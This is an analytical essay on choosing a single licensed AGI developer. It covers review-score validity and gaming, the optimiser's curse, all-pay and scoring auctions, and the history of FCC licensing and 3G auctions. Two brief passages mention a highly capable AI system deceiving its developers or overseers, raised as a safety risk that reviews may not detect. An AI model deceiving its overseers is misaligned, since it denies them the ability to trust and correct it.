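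There is some evidence that falling behind makes competitors less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, has mixed results. A weak laggard, or one only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind developed less safely, but this finding came from exploratory analysis, the race was short and stylised, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. A losing AGI project would also have been among the leaders until the day of the decision, so it might not behave like a weak laggard.

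Gan considers a restriction that binds only one of three labs. When that lab almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing power they devote to such research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction expected if the restriction bound all three labs. An exclusive licence would restrain the losers and let the winner continue, but it could fall short in the same way if some losers escaped it.

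### When the score misleads

Gaming lowers ρ because scores then reflect skill at passing reviews as well as safety. If gaming cuts ρ to one third, the top scorer's risk is 4.8%. That is still lower than the risk under a lottery, but if ρ would otherwise have been 0.8, gaming removes about half of the review's benefit.

It could also push ρ below zero. A careless developer might work on its application while a careful one works on finding and fixing faults, and the careful one might then have more faults to report. At ρ = −0.3 the winner has a risk of 8%, so the authority would do better to draw lots. But even running only the least safe of the five carries a risk of 12.5%, far below the 28% from running them all. In this model, then, a misleading review is a reason to choose the single project some other way, but only a weak reason to let all five run.

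The winner's score overstates its safety even if every applicant is honest. Luck raises some projects' scores and lowers others', and a project with good luck is more likely to come first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The overstatement shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original simulation, put it at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart. The best option then wins 73% of the time. With thirty equally good options, the overstatement grows to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, so a field of five AGI projects is a fairly mild case.

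Taking the winner's score at face value is still a large error in the worked example. Suppose each score equals S plus a random error that averages zero, and ρ is 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2, and the winning score averages 2.33, which would imply a risk of 1%. The winner's true safety averages only 0.58, and its true risk averages 4.1%.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what one believed beforehand. Here, that multiplies the score by ρ², or a quarter, which brings 2.33 back to 0.58. The correction can change the winner only if some scores are more reliable than others. In the opening example of five developers, whose scores average about 72, suppose the winner's 81 rests largely on its own claims, while inspectors have checked most of the runner-up's 78. If the authority moves the 81 halfway to the average and the 78 a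 tenth of the way, they become about 76 and 77, and the runner-up gets the licence. This would also reward developers for letting inspectors in. But somebody has to estimate ρ to decide how far to move each score, and every applicant would argue about it. The correction also assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't remove a bias that an applicant has created by gaming the review.

### The best of a bad field

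Now suppose every project is two standard deviations less safe than expected. Each project's risk is then four times what it was. The ranking is the same, but the top scorer at ρ = 0.5 now has a risk of about 16%.

The optimiser's curse weakens the obvious protection, a minimum score. The winner of this bad field would score 0.33 on average, slightly better than an average project in a normal field. From that score, the authority would estimate a risk of 4%, a quarter of the true figure. It could do better by correcting the winner's score towards the average of the five applicants, which would be around −2, instead of towards the average it had expected before the review. But an average of five noisy scores is itself uncertain by almost one standard deviation. If the reviewers have overlooked a danger that all five projects share, the average will also be too high, and comparing the five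 will not reveal it.

The authority would also have to decide what risk is acceptable. Polborn cites the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance of that was more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could bound the chance so exactly, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. A minimum standard for AGI would raise the same doubt. If the figures in the worked example were real, even a perfect review would leave a risk about eight thousand times Compton's limit, and an authority that applied his rule would license no project.

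## A formal proposal that rewards the safer of two competing models

Competition for a licence could make the applicants safer before the authority chooses between them. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2026) develops a mathematical version of this idea. The regulator sets a minimum standard, as in a threshold review, but also compares models in pairs and awards a premium for the safer one in each pair. Every model that meets the standard can go on sale.

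### How the auction works

The regulator announces a minimum safety level, a deadline, a release date and the premium, which could be a tax credit or a faster review. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safe and submits the model. The regulator tests the models, rejects any below the minimum level, and pairs the rest at random. The developer of the safer model in each pair gets the premium.

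The draw can be unfair. If four models pass, the two safest are paired a third of the time, and the second-safest then earns no premium while a less safe model does. Bornstein and colleagues suggest either repeating the draw many times and paying each developer according to its share of wins, or paying by rank, so that the median model earns half the premium.

The proposal treats the process as an all-pay auction, in which the losers pay their bids too, much as a losing candidate can't recover the cost of an election campaign. Here the bid is the money a developer spends on safety. The money goes to staff, data and computing rather than to the regulator, and the developer can't get it back if the regulator rejects the model or a rival wins the premium.

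Let b be what a developer spends on safety, p the spending that just reaches the minimum, D the value to the developer of releasing its model, and R the value of the premium, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer's payoff, or utility, is then

- −b, if b is less than p, because the regulator rejects the model
- D − b, if b is at least p but the rival's model is safer
- D + R − b, if b is at least p and the rival's model is less safe.

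### Why developers would exceed the minimum

Without the premium, a developer that reaches the minimum gets D no matter how safe its model is, so any further spending is a loss. A developer therefore spends exactly p if D is greater than p and otherwise doesn't apply, which is the first of the two main theorems.

The second theorem adds the premium. Let F(R) be the share of participating developers who value the premium at less than R. If everyone else follows the same rule, a developer's best bid is

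b* = p + R × F(R) − ∫₀ᴿ F(z) dz,

and its expected payoff is D − p + ∫₀ᴿ F(z) dz. The bid is above p for every participant that puts any value on the premium. By spending a little more, a developer overtakes a few more of its possible rivals, and it keeps going until the extra chance of winning R is no longer worth the extra cost. A developer with a larger R goes further, so the safest model comes from whoever values the premium most.

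Bornstein and colleagues solve the case in which developers' total values, D + R, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the premium makes up anything from none to half of that total. Take a developer with D = 0.6 and R = 0.2, and let p be 0.5. Because R is less than half of p, the formula becomes

b* = p + R² × ln(p)/(p − 1) = 0.5 + 0.04 × 1.386 = 0.555.

Under the minimum requirement alone, the developer would spend 0.5 and earn 0.1. With the premium, it spends 11% more than the minimum. It has about a 55% chance of beating its rival, so the premium is worth 0.111 to it on average, and its expected payoff is about 0.155. It earns 0.245 if it wins and 0.045 if it loses.

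The regulator pays for this improvement, giving an average of 0.111 in premium for an extra 0.055 of safety spending. A premium such as a faster review may cost the regulator less than the developer gains. The premium also has to be large, because no developer will spend more than R to win it. Bornstein and colleagues mention a $10,000 tax credit as one possible premium, and $3 billion as a possible value to Google of releasing a new model. The credit would hardly change Google's behaviour. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), another formal model, finds that with perfect enforcement, audits and fines raise safety spending without extra public money, though they cut the profits from adopting AI and may slow adoption.

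The formula in the worked case is also slightly wrong. It counts every developer whose total value exceeds p as a participant, but at p = 0.5 about a fifth of them would lose money at the bids it gives them, because too much of their value comes from a premium they may not win. If they stayed out, everyone else's odds would change. The remaining participants would still exceed the minimum, so the main conclusion still holds.

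### The simulated gains

Bornstein and colleagues report that the premium raises compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. These figures come from the model, with values drawn from two assumed distributions. No developer has taken part in such an auction. The researchers also simulated 100,000 contests and found that a developer does worse by departing from the recommended bid when its rival follows the recommendation. The simulation checks the algebra but doesn't show that real developers would bid this way.

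The 20% is a rise in spending, and safety could rise by more or less than that. The rise in spending also depends on the minimum. With evenly spread values, the researchers' formula for the average bid gives a rise of about 22% when p is 0.2 but only 12% when p is 0.5. A premium therefore adds proportionally less where the minimum is already high, as it presumably would be for AGI.

### What the model takes for granted

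In the model, safety is a single number. Bornstein and colleagues say that a regulator with several measures could weight and combine them, and they cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, as evidence that this is feasible. It is, but a contest makes the weights more important because developers will spend money wherever a point is cheapest. If better privacy protection earns as many points as better security against theft and costs half as much, developers will improve privacy first. An AGI project could then raise its score with little change in the chance of a catastrophe.

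The safety score also has to rise with spending. To test this, the researchers trained image classifiers to tell men from women in photographs of faces, and measured how unequal the errors were between racial groups. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, the measure of inequality fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is good evidence that spending on balanced data can make a small classifier fairer, but it is little evidence about whether spending can stop a highly capable system from deceiving its developers, because perhaps nobody yet knows what to spend the money on.

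Even if safety spending works, developers may undo part of the benefit by racing faster. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a rule that raises the share of computing power each lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% also leads the labs to raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%. Bornstein and colleagues leave speed out of their model, so their developers can't respond this way.

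Every developer in the auction must spend the same amount to reach a given level of safety, so the winner of a pair is the developer that wants the premium more, not necessarily the one that is better at safety work. This matters little if the prize is a tax credit for a finished model, but an AGI licence would cover systems the winner has yet to build. A company that won through one expensive effort might relax afterwards, whereas a company with good engineers and careful habits probably wouldn't.

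Finally, the formal model assumes that the developer and the regulator measure safety on data from the same distribution, and that the regulator sees the true result. In the earlier worked example, this means score validity ρ is 1. The assumption rules out gaming. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of a realistic evaluation to future work, but suggest giving the regulator access to the AI model or its weights, with audits and legal penalties for dishonesty. Where the data differ, they suggest that developers might share theirs with the regulator, but developers would then be supplying some of the data used to judge them. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market*, someone would first have to set up a regulator and develop standard ways to evaluate safety.

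### If only the winner may operate

An exclusive licence would make a developer's whole reward depend on winning its pairing. If the developer in the worked case lost and couldn't release its model, it would be down 0.555 instead of up 0.045. With the same bid and odds, it would expect to lose about 0.11, so it would have to bid differently or stay out. The second theorem would no longer apply, because its proof relies on the right to release a model to cover the cost of reaching the minimum. Bornstein and colleagues also assume that the premium is never worth more than that right.

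A strict minimum could then discourage applicants. Suppose two equally good developers each value the licence at 0.8. If both applied, each would have an even chance of winning, worth 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it costs to qualify. This problem would shrink if the sole right to build AGI were worth far more than any plausible safety budget, as it may well be. Only developers with very poor chances would then stay away.

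The remaining applicants' behavior depends on how much they know about one another. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, study contests in which everyone knows how much each rival values the prize. A higher value can also represent greater ability, since effort is easier for an able contestant. If the values all differ, only the two contestants with the highest values ever bid. The stronger of the two bids a random amount between zero and the weaker one's value, because the weaker could narrowly outbid a predictable bid. The weaker one sometimes bids nothing.

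If five developers value the licence at 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the last three make no effort. The leader's effort averages 0.4 and the runner-up's 0.32, while the effort of whichever of them wins averages 0.51. If the runner-up's value is instead 0.4, and the other three values are lower still, the leader's average effort falls to 0.2, the runner-up makes no effort 60% of the time, and the winner's effort averages 0.23. The leader is as able as before but has less reason to try. A sole licence would therefore improve safety most when two developers are nearly level, and very little when one is far ahead.

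Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, note that excluding particular contestants can help when abilities are public and unequal. If the values are 1, 0.4 and 0.4, barring the leader raises the winner's average effort from at most 0.23 to 0.27, because the other two are evenly matched. An AGI authority could hardly ban an applicant for being the most capable, but it could require more of that applicant.

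A large field of equals has a different drawback, because the winner tends to make less effort than in a field of two. When all the contestants value the prize at 1, their combined effort averages 1, however many compete. The winner's effort averages 0.67 with two contestants but 0.56 if five compete in the same way, because more of the total comes from losers. The losers' safety work would mostly go to waste if their projects closed, so a shortlist of two might produce a safer winner than an open contest.

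Developers that give up could also become more dangerous while they wait for the decision. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. If real developers behave similarly, one that stops trying to win on safety could lead its rivals to take more risks as well.

### One licence or two

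Moldovanu and Sela instead assume that each contestant knows its own ability but only the range of its rivals' abilities. Nearly every contestant then makes some effort, because even a fairly weak one might be facing weaker rivals. More able contestants make more effort.

They ask how to divide a fixed sum of prize money to get the most total effort. If each additional unit of effort is no harder than the last, the whole sum should go to the winner. If each unit is harder than the last, several prizes may be better. A second prize gives the most able contestants less reason to try, because coming second is no longer so bad, but it encourages those of middling ability. They compare a single prize to an exam that only the top student passes, which would lead most students not to bother studying.

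Safety costs probably rise in this way, because developers make the cheapest improvements first. That seems to favour two licences if the aim is to increase total effort, but an authority cares more about the projects it licenses. Moldovanu and Sela give an example with three contestants whose costs vary by up to a factor of two. The table shows the licensed developers' effort, calculated from their formulas with two licences treated as equal halves of the prize.

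| Cost of effort | Licences | Average effort of all three | Effort of the top licensee | Effort of the second licensee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for each unit | One | 0.45 | 0.85 | None licensed |
| Same for each unit | Two | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rising with each unit | One | 0.57 | 0.89 | None licensed |
| Rising with each unit | Two | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

With rising costs, a second licence slightly increases the average effort of the three developers. But the top licensee makes less effort than a sole winner would, and the second licensee makes even less. If the two licensed companies had to compete for customers, each licence might be worth less than half of a monopoly, and effort would fall further. An authority might still want two licences so that it has a fallback, but it should not expect the second licence to make the licensed projects safer.

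Moldovanu and Sela's analysis may not fit the AI industry well. The leading developers hire from one another and publish test results, so each probably has a fair idea of where it stands. An authority that published interim safety scores would bring the contest closer to the one Baye and colleagues describe, in which everyone below second place gives up. Keeping the scores confidential until the decision would help keep weaker applicants trying. Granting two licences would also give more developers a reason to apply. According to *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions with Two Heterogeneous Prizes*, when abilities are public, only the strongest contestant can expect to gain from competing for a single prize, but the strongest two can if there are two identical prizes.

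A contest may also restrain the regulator. *Optimal contests* (2024) mentions work by Letina, Liu and Netzer in which a contest gives a lenient reviewer an incentive to punish contestants that shirk. An official running a threshold review can please every developer by passing them all. If the official can grant only one licence, they must refuse someone, so leniency towards everyone no longer helps a careless applicant, though favouritism towards that applicant still would.

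These results hold whether or not the effort is useful. Baye and colleagues illustrate theirs with companies competing for a monopoly on running a public utility, where the regulator favours whoever lobbies hardest. The companies work as hard as they would in a contest over service quality, but their customers may get nothing for it.

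## Broadcast and mobile phone licences: hearings, contests and auctions

For more than sixty years, regulators in the United States awarded radio and television channels by comparing the applicants, much as an authority would have to compare AGI projects. They heard evidence, applied criteria and chose the applicant they thought best. The cases were slow and led applicants to make some very odd promises, and in 1993 a court threw out the criterion that had decided many of them. Regulators then turned to auctions, which are quicker but don't measure merit.

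### How the hearings worked

In the early 1920s, the Department of Commerce generally let whoever used a frequency first keep it. The Radio Act of 1927 gave a commission the power to choose who could use each frequency, and that commission became the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) describes a bargain in which broadcasters got their licences free and in return took on obligations to the public. The law required the commission to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity" but gave no way to tell which of two applicants would serve it better.

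In 1945, the Supreme Court required the FCC to compare rival applicants. The FCC had received applications for two stations in Michigan that would have interfered with each other. It granted one and set the other for a later hearing. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC*, the Court held that this deprived the second applicant of the hearing Congress had promised, since a hearing is of little use once the frequency has been assigned to someone else. If courts read an AGI licensing law the same way, the authority would have to hear every eligible applicant before choosing one, even if one was clearly ahead.

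Petro's *A New Trial for Solomon* reports that a federal appeals court added in 1949 that the commission had to make findings on every substantial difference between the applicants and then weigh them all together. For years the commission did so without a fixed list of criteria, and the results varied. In 1947 it favoured an owner who planned to run the station himself. In 1950 it chose the applicant whose owners planned to do the least managing, because it liked that applicant's programme plans and civic ties.

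The commission tried to make its decisions more predictable with a policy statement in 1965. The statement had two aims, good service and a wide spread of control over the media. According to KPMG's *History of the Broadcast License Application Process* (2000), a study written for the FCC, it counted against an applicant if it owned other stations or newspapers, especially nearby ones, and in its favour if its owners would work at the station full time. The commission could also consider programme plans, past broadcasting record, efficient use of the frequency, character and anything else an applicant could show to be relevant. A past record usually mattered only if it was unusually good or bad.

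Two commissioners immediately foresaw problems, and both proved right. Rosel Hyde warned that applicants would mould themselves to the published criteria, leaving the commission to decide on trivial differences. Robert E. Lee pointed out that a winner could sell the station to somebody who would have lost the hearing.

Blake (1994), who had practised communications law for thirty years, reports in *FCC Licensing* that applicants came to look alike because they all learned to earn high marks. In one well-known case, an applicant gained an advantage by promising more restrooms than its rival. A contested case could go through an administrative law judge, a review board, the commissioners and the court of appeals, which often took more than a decade and cost, in Blake's words, "a ton of money". Petro mentions a radio station contest that had lasted over ten years, during which one applicant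 died, another divorced and the number of applicants fell from sixteen to three.

Most cases were shorter. The FCC (1999) told Congress that comparative hearings had taken an average of 720 days, against 412 for lotteries and 233 for auctions. These figures run from application to award, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. Even 720 days would be too slow for AGI, since applicants would have replaced the models under review long before the ruling. The authority could decide faster by cutting back appeals, but developers would then have little protection against an official who was wrong or biased.

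### Bechtel v. FCC

The case that ended the hearings began with a small FM station in Selbyville, Delaware. Nine applicants sought the licence, and four remained when the FCC made its decision. Susan Bechtel proposed to hire an experienced manager and to build a station that would reach 21% more people than the eventual winner's. The other three all promised that their owners would help run the station. The FCC gave great weight to this "integration" of ownership and management, so Bechtel's application got little attention.

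By then the commission was scoring integration with a formula. Each owner who would work at the station earned

10,000 × (share of ownership) × (hours per week / 40)²,

and the applicant's score was the sum over its owners. A sole owner who promised 40 hours scored 10,000, one who promised 36 scored 8,100, and one who promised 30 scored 5,625. A lead of 1,250 points counted as clear, and no amount of local knowledge or experience could overcome it. For sole owners, that is a difference of little more than two and a half hours a week. The D.C. Circuit's *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993), the appeals court's second ruling in the case, observes that a newcomer to both broadcasting and the town who promised 40 hours would easily win the preference over a veteran local broadcaster who promised 36. In another case, an applicant whose owner had 31 years' experience lost to one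 whose owners had none.

Officials had to use judgment to apply the seemingly objective formula. They had to decide whether a job counted as management, for example, and treated a director of community affairs as a manager in one case and an ordinary employee in another. In the Selbyville case, the judge chose a company called Anchor, the review board chose its rival Galaxy, and the commissioners chose Anchor again, although all three applied the same policy to the same applicants. Reviewers could easily disagree more about the safety of an unbuilt AI system than these officials did about who would manage a radio station.

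Applicants responded to the formula with what the court's 1992 ruling called "strange and unnatural" arrangements. In the Selbyville case alone, best friends who co-owned an applicant swore not to consult each other about the station. Relatives with broadcasting experience agreed not to help the inexperienced family member who would manage it. People with jobs and families in one city pledged to move to another, and wealthy retirees promised to work in small summer towns they had no connection with. The friends and relatives promised to keep out because the FCC ignored investors who took no part in the station's affairs. An applicant could therefore put forward one partner with a good profile and raise the money from others. In one case, the partner who earned full credit held 10% of the equity and had paid $10 for it.

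The commission usually took these promises at face value. After a year, a winner had to report any departure from its plan, but there was apparently no penalty unless it had lied about its intentions in the application. The winner could also sell the station after a year to a buyer who had made no promises. Until 1982 the commission had discouraged sales within three years, but it relaxed that rule so that stations could pass more quickly to people who would run them better. The aim was sensible, but it meant an applicant could win a station worth several million dollars with a short-lived promise.

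In 1992 the court told the FCC to explain why integration still served the public. The FCC first replied that Bechtel had to show that the policy had stopped working. After another panel of the court criticised that answer, the FCC argued that owners who manage their stations have a stake in the results, take an active interest, and hear more about what the community wants. The court found all three reasons weak. An owner who had paid $10 had little financial stake. An owner who spent every morning at the station earned no credit if the hours came to fewer than twenty, even though that attendance suggested an active interest. The court also thought that an owner would learn more about a town from living there for a long time than from reading the station's mail, yet the FCC treated residence as a minor bonus.

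The lack of evidence seems to have weighed most with the court. The FCC had applied the policy for 28 years and could not show that it produced any of the claimed benefits. Bechtel repeatedly challenged the commission to name one winner who had kept the promise for an appreciable time. The court assumed such winners existed, but the FCC did not name any. In December 1993 the court ruled that the preference was arbitrary and capricious, and therefore unlawful, and ordered the commission to consider Bechtel's application without it.

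The court also made an argument that applies well beyond radio. If a regulator studies good broadcasters to identify the traits that make them succeed, applicants will adopt or fake those traits, and the traits will stop predicting success. If the regulator relies on intuition instead, it creates opportunities for corruption. In the earlier worked example, the first problem lowers score validity ρ as soon as the criteria become public. A developer with a large safety team may be safer today because it is the sort of company that wants one. If the authority awards points for team size, every applicant will have a large team by the deadline, and team size will be a much weaker predictor of safety.

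An AGI authority could avoid some of the FCC's mistakes by putting the promises into the licence, inspecting regularly and forbidding a sale. Testing whether its criteria worked would be much harder, because an authority that licensed one project and closed four would never learn how those four would have turned out. The FCC licensed thousands of stations and could have compared those run by their owners with the rest, although it never did.

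After the ruling, the FCC froze its comparative cases, and at least 48 hearings stalled. Petro proposed replacing the old criteria with a points table. An applicant would get up to 20 points for living in the area and taking part in civic life, up to 15 for broadcasting experience and 10 for having found the free channel. Winners would have to keep the station for three years. This would have been cheaper to run and harder to fake, since nobody can quickly acquire ten years of residence. But Petro offers no evidence that long-term residents run better stations, and the court had faulted the integration criterion for the same lack of evidence.

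### Why incumbents kept their licences

Broadcasters had to renew their licences every few years. A rival could apply for the channel at each renewal, which in principle kept the licence holder under pressure, but the licence holder nearly always won.

In 1969 Cowles Broadcasting applied to renew its licence for a television station in Daytona Beach, Florida, and Central Florida Enterprises applied for the same channel. Cowles had moved its main studio without permission, and five sister companies had pleaded no contest to fifty counts of mail fraud. Central owned no other media, planned to involve its owners more in management and had Black part-owners, all of which the FCC's policies favoured. The commission still renewed Cowles' licence, by four votes to three, because it judged Cowles' past service "substantial". The D.C. Circuit overturned the decision in *Central Florida Enterprises,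 Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979). The court found that the commission had not explained how it weighed the factors, beyond calling the result a matter of "administrative 'feel'", and had in effect presumed that the licence holder should win.

The commission tried again and reached the same result with better reasons. The better a broadcaster's past record, the more weight the commission now gave it at renewal. The commission reasoned that a challenger's plans might not match a service that already existed, that broadcasters would invest more if they expected to keep their licences, and that frequent replacement could disrupt the industry. The D.C. Circuit accepted this in *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), nearly thirteen years after Cowles had applied. The court remained troubled that no television broadcaster had ever lost its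 licence to a challenger at renewal. It wrote that viewers would be "a trifle baffled" to learn that even the worst stations never needed replacing. In radio, however, a challenger had just won for the first time since at least 1961.

The preference for existing licensees had a rational basis, because a station's record is better evidence than a rival's promises. The same would be true of AGI projects, but the incumbent's advantage would be greater. A challenger for a television channel might already run a station in another city, whereas an AGI developer that lost the first round would have been barred from frontier work and would have no recent record to show. Its best engineers might by then be working for the winner. The authority could promise to rerun the contest every two years and still find only one credible applicant. If it wanted real competition at renewal, it would probably have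 to keep a runner-up in business, perhaps by letting that developer train smaller models. In broadcasting, Congress ended competing applications at renewal in 1996.

### Lotteries, then auctions

Decades earlier, the economist Ronald Coase had argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that government officials need not choose who uses a scarce frequency, any more than they need to choose who uses scarce land. If the law clearly defined the rights to a frequency, people could buy and sell them, and the price would direct the frequency to its most valuable use. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes him asking why a commission, rather than ordinary pricing, should decide between the police, a taxi firm, an oil company and a broadcaster. Coase acknowledged that Leo Herzel, a law student, had proposed selling frequencies in 1951.

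Congress did not follow this advice for more than thirty years. Hazlett argues that regulators and politicians valued the influence that free licences gave them. The Constitution limits direct control of what stations broadcast, but a broadcaster that depends on a commission for a valuable free licence has reason to please the commission. An AGI authority would have the same kind of leverage over a company whose whole business depended on one licence. This leverage may be useful for getting more safety testing, but the authority could also abuse it to get political favours.

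Comparative hearings finally became unmanageable when the FCC had to license mobile phones. It had more than 1,400 cellular licences to award, two in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the 30 largest markets and found that many applicants were about equally good. Some in Congress favoured drawing lots between such applicants. They thought a hearing could identify a good group, but that choosing among the best two or three wasn't worth the expense. Some research funders have tried lotteries for grants for a similar reason. Congress authorised licence lotteries in 1981, and the FCC used them for cellular licences from 1984 to 1989.

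However, the FCC opened the draw to anyone who could show on paper that they had the money and skill to build a network, rather than first narrowing the field to a few strong applicants. Firms known as application mills produced the paperwork in bulk, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or more than 250 for each licence. Many entrants planned to sell the licence if they won rather than run a phone company. Hazlett estimates that the lotteries wasted between $500 million and $1 billion. At one point, disputes about cheating held up a third of the rural licences.

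A lottery for AGI would not draw 400,000 entries if applicants needed a working frontier model to enter. A large company might still split itself into several applicants to improve its chances, much as broadcasters set up artificial partnerships. If the winner could sell its licence, the licence would end up with whichever developer could pay the most, as the cellular licences did, and the lottery would only decide who got the money.

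Since the lotteries led to private sales anyway, many people asked why the government shouldn't sell the licences itself and keep the proceeds. In 1993 Congress permitted auctions for most non-broadcast licences. The first auction began on 25 July 1994 and sold ten national paging licences for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding. In 1997 Congress extended auctions to commercial broadcasting, and the FCC settled its remaining frozen comparative cases under the new law.

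Kwerel and Strack, two FCC officials, argue in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001) that auctions are better than hearings. Applicants in a hearing improve their chances by spending on lawyers, engineers and lobbying, most of which is useless to the public, while applicants in an auction do so by bidding more, and the winner's money goes to the government. Auction rules are also clearer and harder to manipulate in favour of one applicant. By then the FCC had held 32 auctions and raised more than $32 billion. The Congressional Budget Office also concluded that auctions had been quicker and cheaper than hearings and lotteries.

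Blake was less enthusiastic. He expected auctions to favour rich incumbents, some of which might bid for frequencies partly to keep a rival from using them. He also predicted that winners who had bid too much would ask to be let off their obligations. Several firms that had bought mobile licences on credit did go bankrupt, and the FCC relaxed payment terms to prevent more defaults. An AGI developer that had overpaid would have a similar reason to ask for fewer safety tests, and the government might find it hard to refuse if the only licensed project would otherwise collapse.

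### Britain's auction and Sweden's contest

In 2000 Britain auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, then a new technology. Sweden awarded its 3G licences that year through a beauty contest, in which its telecoms regulator judged written applications against stated criteria.

| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 13 | 10 |
| Licences | 5 | 4 |
| Winners | Vodafone, BT, Orange, One2One and the newcomer TIW | Europolitan, Tele2, Orange and Hi3G |
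| Price | £22.5 billion in total | 100,000 kronor each (about £7,000), plus a small annual share of turnover |
| Coverage to be reached | 80% of the population by the end of 2007 | About 99.98% of the population by the end of 2003 |
| What happened | One operator missed the deadline and caught up within months | All missed the deadline, and Orange left without opening a network |

The British government fixed the coverage requirement in advance, so bidders competed only on price. It reserved one of the five licences for a newcomer, and the bidding lasted 150 rounds over seven weeks. The licences sold for about £4 billion to £6 billion each. These prices turned out to be very high for a service that took years to attract customers, and the companies' shareholders bore much of the loss. But the coverage requirement was modest enough to meet. When BT's former mobile business, by then called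 O2, fell short at the end of 2007, the regulator threatened to shorten its licence, and O2 reached the target in the first half of 2008.

In Sweden, the regulator checked whether each plan was feasible and then compared how many people and how much territory the applicants would cover, and how soon. Money played almost no part in the choice. Each winner promised to reach 8.86 million people, almost the whole population, within three years. This was very ambitious because Sweden is large and thinly populated outside the south, and none of the winners managed it. The rejection of Telia, the country's biggest mobile operator, was one of the most surprising decisions in the contest. It made little difference to who served Swedish customers, because Telia soon formed a joint company with Tele2 to build and share a network.

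The winners of the Swedish contest started building early, and for several years Sweden probably had wider 3G coverage than Britain. The companies broke their promise of 99.98% coverage, but that promise may still have led to more coverage than a requirement of 80% would have. But the contest was a poor way to tell the applicants apart. All the winners promised nearly the same thing, and the regulator could not have known from the applications which of them would leave.

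Promises made in the contest were also easier to check than an AGI developer's safety promises would be. Anyone can test mobile coverage by driving around with a phone, and people in a village without a signal notice. If a developer promised that its model would never deceive its overseers, nobody could check the promise so directly. The authority might not discover that the winner had promised too much until the model had done harm.

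### What a bid reveals

A bid in the British auction showed what a company expected to earn from the licence. The company had to pay what it bid, so exaggerating would have cost it money. Kwerel and Strack argue that whoever values a frequency most is generally best at giving customers what they want. This is plausible for mobile phones because the licence's value comes from what customers pay for the service.

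The argument doesn't extend to safety, because a bidder, like a shareholder, would bear only part of the harm from an AGI accident. Suppose two developers each expect a sole AGI licence to earn $100 billion, or nothing if there is a catastrophe. The careful one would spend $10 billion on safety and run a 1% risk of catastrophe, while the careless one would spend nothing and run a 5% risk. The licence is worth $89 billion to the careful developer and $95 billion to the careless one, so the careless one would win the auction.

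Legal liability could reverse the result. If a catastrophe would cost either company more than $150 billion in damages on top of its lost profits, the licence would be worth more to the careful one. That is a lot of money even for a leading AI company, and after a sufficiently large catastrophe there may be no court to award it. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but an insurer would have to estimate the risk, which is the same problem the authority faces.

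Kwerel and Strack also argue that a high price for a licence does not affect how the winner runs its business afterwards, since the money is gone whatever the winner does next. This is right for a financially healthy company, but one that had borrowed heavily to win might behave differently. If a slow, careful launch meant certain bankruptcy, the owners could prefer to hurry and risk an accident, because bankruptcy would lose them the company just as an accident would.

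An authority could still combine an auction with a minimum safety standard by rejecting every project below the standard and selling the licence to the highest bidder among the rest. Kwerel and Strack note that a government can attach the same conditions to a licence however it chooses the holder. With a combined scheme, the authority would not have to rank the projects, but it would lose the main benefit of a comparative review, because the highest bidder could well be the project that had only just met the standard.

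### Adding safety to the bid

A scoring auction is an attempt to get the benefits of both methods. Each applicant offers a price and a level of quality, and a published formula turns the two into one score. Governments often buy roads and computer systems this way. For an AGI licence, the simplest formula is

score = b + wq,

where b is the fee the developer offers, q is its safety rating and w is the amount of money that one point of safety is worth to the authority. The highest score wins.

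Under this formula, a developer can choose its most profitable safety level without considering what the licence is worth or what its rivals bid. Suppose the licence is worth V to the developer and reaching a rating of q costs it c(q). To reach a total score of T, it must offer a fee of T − wq, which leaves it with a profit of V − T + [wq − c(q)]. Only the part in square brackets depends on q, so the developer improves safety until one more point would cost more than w, then competes on the fee. If the authority sets w equal to the real value of a point of safety, each developer makes the improvements that are worth their cost. Unlike in the all-pay auctions described earlier, the losers do not pay their fees, though they may already have spent money on safety.

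Suppose that w is $10 million and that reaching a rating of q costs (q²/8) million dollars. The developer chooses a rating of 40, spending $200 million and getting credit worth $400 million.

But somebody still has to measure q. Suppose a developer can also add g points to its rating by gaming the review, at a cost of g²/4 million dollars. It spends $100 million to add 20 points and gets $200 million of credit for them. Its rating is then 60, although its real safety is 40, and it can beat an honest rival unless the licence is worth at least $100 million more to the rival. If the authority raises w to $15 million to get more safety, real safety rises to 60. But the net gain from gaming also rises, from $100 million to $225 million, so the honest rival is more likely to lose.

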